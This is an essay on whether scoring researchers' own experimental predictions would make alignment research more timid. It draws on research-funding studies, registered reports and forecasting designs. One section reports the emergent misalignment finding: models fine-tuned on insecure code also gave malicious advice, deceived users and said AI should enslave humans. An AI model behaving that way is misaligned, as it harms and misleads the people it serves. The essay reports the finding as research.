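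A Hughes appointment increased the number of papers a scientist published by an estimated 39%. The number among the most cited 5% of papers in the life sciences rose by 55%, and the number among the top 1% nearly doubled. Hughes investigators also published 35% more papers that did worse than anything they had written before their appointment.

Azoulay and colleagues treat the flops as a sign that the scientists were taking bigger risks. But the total number of papers rose by about as much as the number of flops, so these figures don't show that a typical paper became more likely to flop. The papers' topics are better evidence of risk-taking. After their appointments, Hughes investigators worked on newer topics than the prize winners did, and their topics overlapped about 10% less with their own earlier ones. A wider range of journals cited their work.

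For about three years after the appointments, the two groups published at similar rates. The Hughes investigators pulled ahead only after four or five years, so an evaluation at three years would have found no benefit from the extra freedom.

When Hughes investigators, whose work was newer, applied for NIH grants, they got worse scores than the prize winners did. Their riskier ideas may have put reviewers off, but they may also have put less effort into their applications because they had another source of money.

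No one assigned these scientists to funders at random, and the institute may be good at spotting people who are about to try something new. Matching on past publications can't rule that out. Hughes investigators also had more money, and they did not publish more papers per dollar than scientists with NIH grants. They received longer appointments, control over projects, expert feedback and larger budgets together, so the study can't show how much each contributed.

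Hughes investigators and NIH-funded scientists both had their work measured, and both could lose funding if it went badly. The Hughes investigators had more freedom to choose their projects and used it to explore, whereas surgeons with report cards used their freedom to avoid difficult patients. A bad result soon counted against a surgeon, but a Hughes investigator had several years to recover from one. Neither funder scored scientists on how well they predicted their results, although the NIH came closer by asking them to plan experiments far ahead.

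### Committing to a study before the results

In a registered report, researchers submit their question and methods to a journal before they know the results. Reviewers judge whether the question is important and the methods are sound. If the journal accepts the plan, it promises to publish the paper whatever the researchers find.

Nearly all the hypotheses in published psychology studies turn out to be supported, as Haeffel (2022) observes in *Psychology needs to get tired of winning*. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared the first hypothesis in each of 71 registered reports with the first hypothesis in each of 152 ordinary psychology papers. The results supported the hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered reports.

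A forecaster would get a better prediction score by choosing the ordinary papers. Someone who knew only these rates would expect a Brier score of about 0.04 from saying 96% for each ordinary paper, and about 0.25 from saying 44% for each registered report, which is no better than saying 50% every time. Yet a reader would learn about four times as much from each registered report's result, 0.99 bits compared with 0.24.

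Psychologists may not be choosing bolder questions when a journal promises to publish the result either way. If 44% of hypotheses were correct in both formats, and ordinary journals published every positive result but only one in 31 negative ones, 96% of their papers would still report positive results. Scheel and colleagues consider selective publication a plausible part of the explanation, along with methods that produce too many false positives. Researchers who expect a negative result also have more reason to choose a format that guarantees publication.

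Ratings of the papers test more directly whether committing in advance makes research dull. Soderberg, Errington and colleagues (2021) asked 353 researchers to review papers from a set of 29 registered reports and 57 comparison papers in psychology and neuroscience. According to Times Higher Education's *Peer review before research tied to better science*, about half the comparison papers had the same lead author as a registered report, and the rest were on similar topics in the same journal. Reviewers rated the work before they knew the results, after they knew them, and after reading the whole paper.

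The registered reports scored better than the comparison papers on all 19 criteria, including rigor, importance, creativity and innovation. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Members in the Media*, reviewers found them more rigorous but about as creative and novel, so their advantage in originality was probably small.

However, the researchers had chosen the format themselves. People might use registered reports for their most careful work, or for questions they already thought were interesting. Tim Errington, one of the study's lead authors, says in the Center for Open Science's *Initial evidence that registered reports are associated with greater research rigor* that this makes the study's conclusions about cause less certain than those of a randomized trial. *NSF Science of Science Proposal* (Nosek and colleagues, 2022) proposes such a trial, which would help show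 whether the format improves research or attracts people who would have done better work anyway.

Even a successful trial would not show that scoring predictions is harmless. Researchers who submit registered reports say what they expect to find, but they don't have to give a probability, and the journal publishes the paper even if they are wrong. They can commit to an uncertain question because a surprising answer won't count against them. Scoring their predictions with a Brier score would remove part of that protection.

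## Would scoring predictions push alignment research toward safe projects?

Whether a public prediction score would make alignment research more timid depends partly on where the field's most useful results come from.

### The case against scoring

Suppose many of the most important results are unexpected. A researcher who finds one will usually have given it a low probability beforehand. If she gave it 10%, her best work of the year gets a Brier score of 0.81, where 0 is the best possible score and 1 is the worst.

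Surprising findings often begin as an odd result in a project about something else. To follow up on that result, a researcher has to leave a plan she understands for experiments whose outcomes she can't predict well. If she cares about her prediction score, she has a reason to finish the plan instead.

Scoring could also draw effort away from questions that take years to settle. *How To Make Prediction Markets Useful For Alignment Work*, a 2022 forum post by an alignment researcher, lists the questions that guide its author's daily work. They include which recent papers on the inner workings of AI models will look correct and valuable in a year or two, and whether infrabayes, a mathematical theory, will ever help with real AI systems. A Brier score requires a clear answer by a fixed date, so people scored every year would have reason to prefer projects that produce clear answers quickly.

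### Emergent misalignment as a test

In February 2025, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues reported a result that seems to fit the worry well. They fine-tuned AI models (trained them further on a narrow set of examples) to write insecure computer code without warning the user. The models then also behaved badly, though not every time, on subjects unrelated to code. Their responses included malicious advice, deception and claims that AI should enslave humans. The team called this emergent misalignment.

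Before publishing, the team surveyed researchers who did not know the results. The researchers read a long list of possible results, including the real ones, and judged how surprising each would be. Evans, whose description of the survey is quoted in the blog post *On Emergent Misalignment*, says they found the real results highly surprising, especially the models' mentions of Hitler and hostility to humans.

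Hiding the real results in a list was a good precaution, because people who know what happened tend to think they would have predicted it. But the respondents rated surprise rather than stating probabilities, so nobody can calculate what they would have scored. They may also have expected something strange to happen but still been surprised by these particular results. At least one person in the field said afterwards that he had long expected training to affect models in ways nobody could foresee. That was a reasonable expectation, but it would not have led him to put a high probability on a model praising dictators after being trained on bad code.

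The project's history fits the worry less well. Betley explains in the same post that the team had trained the insecure models for an earlier study of whether models can describe behavior they have learned. The team also asked the models whether they were aligned with human values, and the models gave themselves low ratings. The researchers then checked whether the models really were misaligned.

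Nobody had to choose this project when it looked unlikely to succeed. At the start of the earlier study, a researcher whose predictions were scored would have been predicting whether models could describe their own behavior. By the time the team tested for misalignment, it had evidence that the people it surveyed lacked.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the researchers would have given broad misalignment a 3% chance before the models rated themselves and a 30% chance afterwards. The expected Brier score for testing it rises from 0.03 to 0.21. The higher chance makes the test much more worthwhile, but also much worse for a forecaster's record. Scoring is therefore most dangerous when a researcher has noticed something odd and has to decide whether to pursue it.

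Scoring would also have made follow-up work more attractive. Quanta Magazine (2025) reports that by June, researchers at Imperial College London had found emergent misalignment in models trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports. It was more common in those models than in models trained on insecure code. Anyone predicting that result had more to go on than Betley's team did, because they could read Betley's paper. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, said he would not have predicted the original finding and called it possibly the best AI news of 2025 so far.

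Emergent misalignment is only one case, and it is well known partly because it was surprising, so it can't show how many of the field's important results surprised people or how many came from careful work on a predictable plan.

### The case for scoring

An honest forecast of 10% does little harm to a track record on average. Its expected score is 0.09, well below the 0.25 for a forecast of 50%, and it scores 0.81 only one time in ten. If a researcher's 49 other predictions average 0.10, one discovery to which she had given a 10% chance raises her average to 0.114. Few employers would care about that difference if they knew what she had discovered.

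Even without scoring, the evidence about reviewers and funders suggests that grants and journals favor predictable projects, and some alignment researchers already complain about experiments whose results they consider obvious. Scoring would do serious harm here only if it made this preference noticeably stronger.

Predictable projects may also be rarer than they look. One alignment researcher reviewed his AI papers and found only two where he could have predicted the results of the first algorithm he tried. He thinks people overestimate how predictable research is because they are used to reading finished papers. The method in a published paper usually works, and readers learn what to expect from the introduction. If his experience is typical, a researcher who wanted a better score would find few safe projects to switch to.

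One of his two exceptions was a set of baseline results, meant only for comparison with later research. It became his most cited AI paper, although he later doubted that he would have predicted it. A predictable project can therefore be very useful to other people.

Unscored judgment has almost no check. After the emergent misalignment paper came out, many people on Twitter said they had expected the result. *On Emergent Misalignment* argues that most of them misremembered what they had believed, but the only evidence against them came from a survey. Expert opinion is a weak substitute for a track record. The safety researchers whom Baig and colleagues recruited reached only 68% agreement, even after discussion and on the judgments they were most confident about.

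If nobody can predict experiments well, however, scores will mostly reflect luck and the choice of projects. Scoring would still correct overconfidence, but it would do little to identify the researchers with the best judgment.

### Schemes that researchers already use

Alignment researchers do write down predictions, usually with nothing at stake. In a 2023 project, a team studied an AI that had learned to find cheese in a maze. The researchers recorded their predictions separately so that they could tell which results had really surprised them. Before publishing, they posted a list of questions and invited readers to give probabilities. One team member told readers that someone who predicts wrongly should not look worse than someone who makes no prediction. A public score would break that rule, because only people who made predictions could get a bad score.

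Other schemes ask outsiders to make the predictions. *How To Make Prediction Markets Useful For Alignment Work* argues that nearly all AI questions on prediction markets were about how fast AI would improve, which rarely helped its author decide what to work on. It suggests that a newer researcher promise to rank several topics by importance in a few years, and open a market now on where each will rank. A reader did so, with a draft list that included infrabayes and three other research programs. This sets a date for settling a question about lasting value, but the researcher who settles the market can also bet on it, or change her ranking to match the price.

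FutureSearch, a forecasting company, forecasts what AI safety grant proposals will achieve. In one case, it noted that the criteria for success were extremely strict, which would lower the odds for even a good project. Donors who compared grants by these odds would favor applicants who had promised less.

None of these schemes pays or promotes people for predicting their own results well, so they show that researchers will make predictions, but not how researchers would choose projects if their careers depended on the scores.

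### Stakes, freedom and the source of value

The effect of scoring should depend on how much is at stake. Suppose a researcher completes ten projects a year and makes the same number of predictions about each. If she replaces a project that has a 95% chance of success with one that has a 25% chance, her expected average worsens by 0.14/10 = 0.014. If her employer pays a bonus of $1,000 for each improvement of 0.01, the switch costs her $1,400. She might gladly pay that for a chance at an important result, but she might avoid the switch if her contract depended on keeping her average below a fixed limit and she was already close to it.

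Scoring can push a researcher toward safe projects only if she is also free to choose what she works on. A junior researcher whose mentor assigns the project can only make better or worse predictions about it, while an independent researcher can look for a different project. Scoring is therefore safest for people with little choice of project, but their scores are also the least informative about their taste in projects.

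Finally, the harm from scoring depends on where the value of alignment research lies. Scoring does little harm if the value lies in long shots that people can recognize, and more if it lies in open-ended work with several plausible results. Discoveries like emergent misalignment depend mostly on whether researchers can take time to follow up an odd result. Scoring would not affect whether the odd result turns up, but it could discourage researchers from investigating it.

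These conditions could differ between teams in one organization. A team that checks a new model before release mostly needs reliable answers to known questions, and predicting those answers well is part of its job, while a team looking for unknown problems needs to get some results it didn't predict.

### Why the platforms' remedies don't fit

Forecasting platforms can correct for easy questions because many people answer the same ones. Usually only one person makes a prediction about a research project, so there is no crowd forecast to subtract and no average score to fill in when someone skips a question.

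Statistical adjustment fails for the same reason. Suppose a researcher averages 0.20 on her own projects. She may be 0.05 better than the average forecaster on projects with a difficulty of 0.25, or 0.05 worse on projects with a difficulty of 0.15. Her scores are the same in both cases, so scoring more projects of the same kind will not show which is true.

A lab also can't require every researcher to run every experiment, the way a forecasting platform can require everyone to answer all its questions. There is no complete list of the projects a researcher could have chosen but didn't. Rules about timing are hard to copy too. A platform can hide the crowd's forecast for a week, but a lab can't stop a researcher from looking at her own early data.

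She also has more control over the answer than a forecaster usually does. She runs the experiment, often decides when it is finished, and may be the one who judges whether it worked. Any design that scores her on her own project has to account for this.

### Predicting other people's experiments

The simplest way to keep scoring from affecting which projects a researcher chooses is to leave her own projects out of her score. An organizer could collect 100 experiments that other teams are about to run and ask every researcher to predict all the results. Nobody could then improve her score by choosing safer work.

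*Research Taste Exercises* (2021) recommends an informal version of scoring predictions. Researchers have tens or hundreds of ideas for each one they try. When someone else publishes a test of one of those ideas, a researcher can compare the result with what she expected without running the test herself.

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, tried something close to the formal version. They asked experts in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text, which of two research ideas from published papers had worked better on a set of tests. The ideas might be two ways of tricking a model into answering harmful requests. There were 45 pairs of ideas on five topics, one of them alignment, and five experts for each topic.

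The majority of the five was right on 22 of the 45 pairs (48.9%). With so few pairs, this is consistent with a true accuracy anywhere from about 34% to 63%. Wen and colleagues also picked out the most accurate expert on each topic, and these five together were right 60% of the time. This isn't evidence of skill, because they were chosen for their accuracy on the same pairs. If five people each guessed at random on nine pairs, the best score would be 69% on average.

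The experts did not agree much either. On average they sided with the majority on their topic 75% of the time, but five people voting by coin toss would do so 69% of the time, because each person's own vote counts towards the majority.

Wen and colleagues had trained an AI model on 6,000 earlier pairs and let it search older papers. It got 64.4% of the 45 pairs right, compared with 77% of the full set of 1,585, so the 45 were probably harder than usual. Experts might do better on ordinary pairs, or on experiments closer to their own work.

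A common list therefore needs to be long. Someone whose true accuracy is 60% would need about 100 pairs to beat a coin toss by two standard errors. The experts spent nine minutes on each pair, so 100 pairs would take 15 hours.

The descriptions also need to be precise enough to predict from. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had two AI models carry out the same 66 ideas for improving machine learning programs. The results were close for 58 of them. Some of the other eight left choices open, such as which extra data to use, so the two models in effect ran different experiments. If a list contains many descriptions like that, a forecaster has to guess what the other team will choose.

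Some gaming remains possible. A researcher may have heard about a colleague's early results, and staff at a large lab will hear more of these than an independent researcher. Wen and colleagues dropped three answers because the expert had already read both papers. Whoever writes the list can also favor one specialty. The score doesn't directly measure what an employer wants to know, since someone who predicts other people's experiments well may be bad at choosing her own.

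### A panel for each project

An organizer could instead recruit a small panel for each project. The researcher states her probability, and the panelists read the same plan and state theirs. She then gets a relative score, here the panel's Brier score minus her own, so higher is better.

Scoring a researcher against a panel's forecasts treats surprises more fairly. Suppose the panel gives a result a 5% chance, she gives it 20%, and it happens. She scores 0.64 and the panel scores 0.9025, where lower is better, so she gains 0.26. If her record were a plain average of her own scores, the same discovery would have hurt it. If 20% was the true probability, she could expect to gain 0.0225 before the experiment.

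People already collect such forecasts for individual studies. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes forecasts of a randomized trial that tested whether AI models help beginners with laboratory work, which matters for the risk of biological weapons. Forecasters predicted the main outcome before the results were in. In the trial, 5.2% of the people with AI models completed all three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

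*Forecasting the Results of Experiments* describes a pilot that collected forecasts for three registered reports in economics and varied how people entered them. The forecasts were mostly similar across formats, but people gave higher numbers when the slider covered a wider range. The organizer, rather than the researcher, should therefore set the range before anyone sees the plan.

Panels take time, so a lab might use AI models instead of people. Bansal and colleagues tested five models on 269 ideas for improving machine learning programs. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, was right 82% of the time about whether a change would help or hurt. Its predicted changes and the actual ones shared 49% of their variation, compared with 13% for the weakest model.

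Bansal and colleagues conclude that every model underestimated how much an idea would change the result. For an actual change of 2 units, Opus 5.5 predicted about 1.2 on average. But any honest forecaster who is unsure will underestimate the largest changes, because she can't tell in advance which ones they will be. The same figures also imply that when Opus 5.5 predicted a change of 1 unit, the actual change averaged about 0.8, so its predictions were slightly too bold. A panel of such models could be useful on typical experiments, but it can't be expected to recognize most breakthroughs beforehand.

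An AI panel would also predict results better on some subjects than others. GPT-6 Astra's predictions accounted for 81% of the variation in results on one task and 2% on another. A researcher who learned where the panel was weak could choose projects on those subjects and beat it without much skill.

*Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) found that, across more than 2,600 records of AI experiments, models ranked new ideas more accurately after learning from past experiments in the same setting. This suggests that a lab could strengthen its panel by giving it the records of earlier work, since a researcher who alone had those records would look more talented than she was.

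Private pilot data causes a more serious version of the same problem. Suppose the researcher with a 25% project secretly runs the pilot described earlier, which is right nine times out of ten. If the panel forecasts 25%, she can expect to beat it by 0.107 per project, far more than most good forecasters manage on a public platform. Her advantage would come from having seen the pilot when the panel hadn't. The organizer can reduce this advantage by collecting both forecasts before any data exists, or by giving the panel everything she has, but neither works if she conceals the pilot.

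She could also write a plan that leaves out a known weakness, or ask friends on the panel to forecast badly. Anonymous plans and randomly chosen panelists would help, though in a small field people often recognize each other's work.

The organizer should keep the panel's forecast sealed until the experiment is over, because a low forecast could otherwise become a reason to cancel the project. *Research Taste Exercises* quotes Christian Szegedy, an AI researcher, as saying that most of his best work began as ideas that people around him dismissed. The article sees a lot of truth in this but warns about survivorship bias, since researchers whose dismissed ideas failed have less reason to tell the story.

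A panel can only judge the experiments someone thinks to propose. *Can Frontier Models Autocomplete Safety Research*, a 2026 forum post, describes a test in which AI models saw the main claim of a safety paper and guessed which other experiments its authors had run. For one of the four papers, the models together found all eight hidden experiments. For a follow-up to the emergent misalignment work, they found only two of seven, although each model proposed up to 64 experiments.

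Five of those seven experiments concerned the same training technique, so the models lost most of the total by missing one idea. The test covered only four papers, so it is weak evidence about alignment research in general. It does show that choosing the right experiment is a separate skill from predicting its result, and a panel score measures only the skill of prediction.

### Scoring a random sample

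In another design, researchers commit to their projects first. Later, an organizer picks some of their experiments at random and scores only the predictions about those. This saves work, and the organizer can write the questions, which prevents researchers from choosing easy ones.

Random sampling alone does not remove the incentive to choose safe projects. A random sample has the same expected average score as the full record, so a researcher who knows she will be scored can still raise her expected score by choosing safer projects. Scoring cannot influence project choice in the first year, because researchers choose those projects before they know about the scheme, but it can in later years.

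The organizer can fix this by sampling equally from easy and uncertain experiments. Suppose two researchers both know the true chances and run 60 experiments each. The first runs 50 with a 95% chance of success and 10 with a 25% chance, while the second runs 30 of each. Their expected average scores over all experiments are 0.071 and 0.118. If the organizer instead scores five experiments of each kind, both researchers can expect an average of 0.118, so running extra safe experiments no longer helps the first.

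Someone other than the researcher has to sort the experiments, because otherwise she could call a safe one uncertain. The organizer also needs a rule for people who have no uncertain experiments. With only ten predictions, luck also has a large effect on the average score. Even for a forecaster who knows every true probability, it produces a standard deviation of about 0.065, which is more than the difference between many good and ordinary forecasters.

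Sampling works only if the organizer has a complete list to draw from, including experiments that researchers later abandoned. *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments* considers a public register for the field, linked to a journal that would publish results regardless of outcome. Its author worries that reviewing entries would take up experts' time and that some safety work has to stay private. Visible gaps in the register might also point newcomers to dangerous research. He concludes that the register doesn't seem like a very good idea.

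A private register inside one organization would avoid the problems of publication. Researchers could still run a quick test first and register the experiment only if the test went well. Computer logs would show some of these tests, but not a result that a colleague mentioned in conversation.

### Private scores for learning

A researcher has little reason to avoid uncertain projects if only she sees her scores and nobody rewards her for them. Advice to new alignment researchers recommends this kind of private practice, such as writing down what they expect before an experiment, guessing what a mentor will say before asking, and predicting a paper's results before reading them. The same advice treats being wrong at first as normal, because seeing an exciting idea fail is one of the best ways to become less overconfident.

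Small experiments test a researcher's calibration faster than whole projects do. Suppose she says 70% whenever the true chance is 50%. It takes about 25 predictions for the gap to reach two standard errors. With one prediction per three-month project, that is more than six years. With one per daily experiment, it is five working weeks, but the result measures her judgment of daily experiments, which may not carry over to choosing a project.

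Even a private average score can mislead a researcher who treats it as a measure of progress, because a month of uncertain experiments will worsen it. She would learn more from checking how often her 70% predictions came true, or from comparing her scores with a colleague's on the same experiments.

If scores are private, outsiders can't use them to check a researcher's claim to good taste, which was the purpose of the original proposal. Researchers applying for jobs can still mention a good record and keep quiet about a bad one. Once employers start asking for these records, the scores are no longer private in any useful sense, and researchers will choose predictions with employers in mind.

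### A bonus for difficulty

The last design pays researchers extra for uncertain projects. An expert who knows the true probability q has an expected Brier score of q(1 − q), so the obvious bonus is the same amount. If the employer pays this bonus and subtracts the Brier score, an honest, well-informed researcher has an expected payoff of zero on every project, safe or not.

The employer doesn't know q, and it is tempting to use the researcher's own report, r, in its place. Her expected payoff is then

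r(1 − r) − [(r − q)² + q(1 − q)].

The first term is largest when she reports 50%, so it pulls her away from the truth. The best report is halfway between her real belief and 50%:

r = (q + 0.5)/2.

Someone who believes 90% does best by saying 70%. If she is honest, her bonus is 0.09 and her expected Brier score is 0.09, for a payoff of zero. If she says 70%, her bonus rises to 0.21 but her expected Brier score rises only to 0.13, for a payoff of 0.08. Someone who believes 10% should say 30%. The Brier score is proper on its own, but adding this bonus makes the rule improper.

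The employer therefore has to base the bonus on someone else's forecast. If a panel gives a probability of c, the employer can pay c(1 − c). Her own report can't change that amount, so honesty is again her best choice.

The panel must not see her report before making its own forecast. Suppose she believes the probability is 90% and the panel's members would say the same on their own, but they move halfway towards whatever she says. Her report then affects the bonus by changing their forecasts, and she does best by saying 74%.

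Even with an independent panel, a bonus of c(1 − c) is a problem because it depends on how uncertain the panel feels, not on how wrong it turns out to be. The alternative is to give her the panel's actual Brier score as the bonus once the result is known. The table compares her expected payoffs when she knows the true probability and reports it.

| Panel's forecast | True probability | Payoff with a bonus of c(1 − c) | Payoff with the panel's Brier score as the bonus |
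|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | 25% | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 95% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 25% | 5% | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| 5% | 25% | −0.14 | 0.04 |

When the panel is right, both bonuses remove the advantage of safe projects. The last row resembles emergent misalignment, where other researchers thought a result very unlikely and the team had reason to take it more seriously. The researcher loses by pursuing this project under the first bonus, because the panel's confidence makes it look easy, but she gains under the second. The second bonus is the same as the relative score from the panel design, since it equals the panel's score minus her own.

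The size of the bonus matters too. If the employer doubled the c(1 − c) bonus to encourage bold work, the best choice would be a project that everyone agrees has a 50% chance, whether or not anybody needs the answer. An accurate bonus only removes a reason to avoid uncertain projects, so someone still has to judge which of them are worth doing.

As the third row of the table shows, this design lets a researcher gain the most from a project whose result she already knows but which looks like a coin toss to the panel. She may know the result because she understands the subject unusually well, which is the talent the employer wants to find, or because she has already secretly run the experiment.
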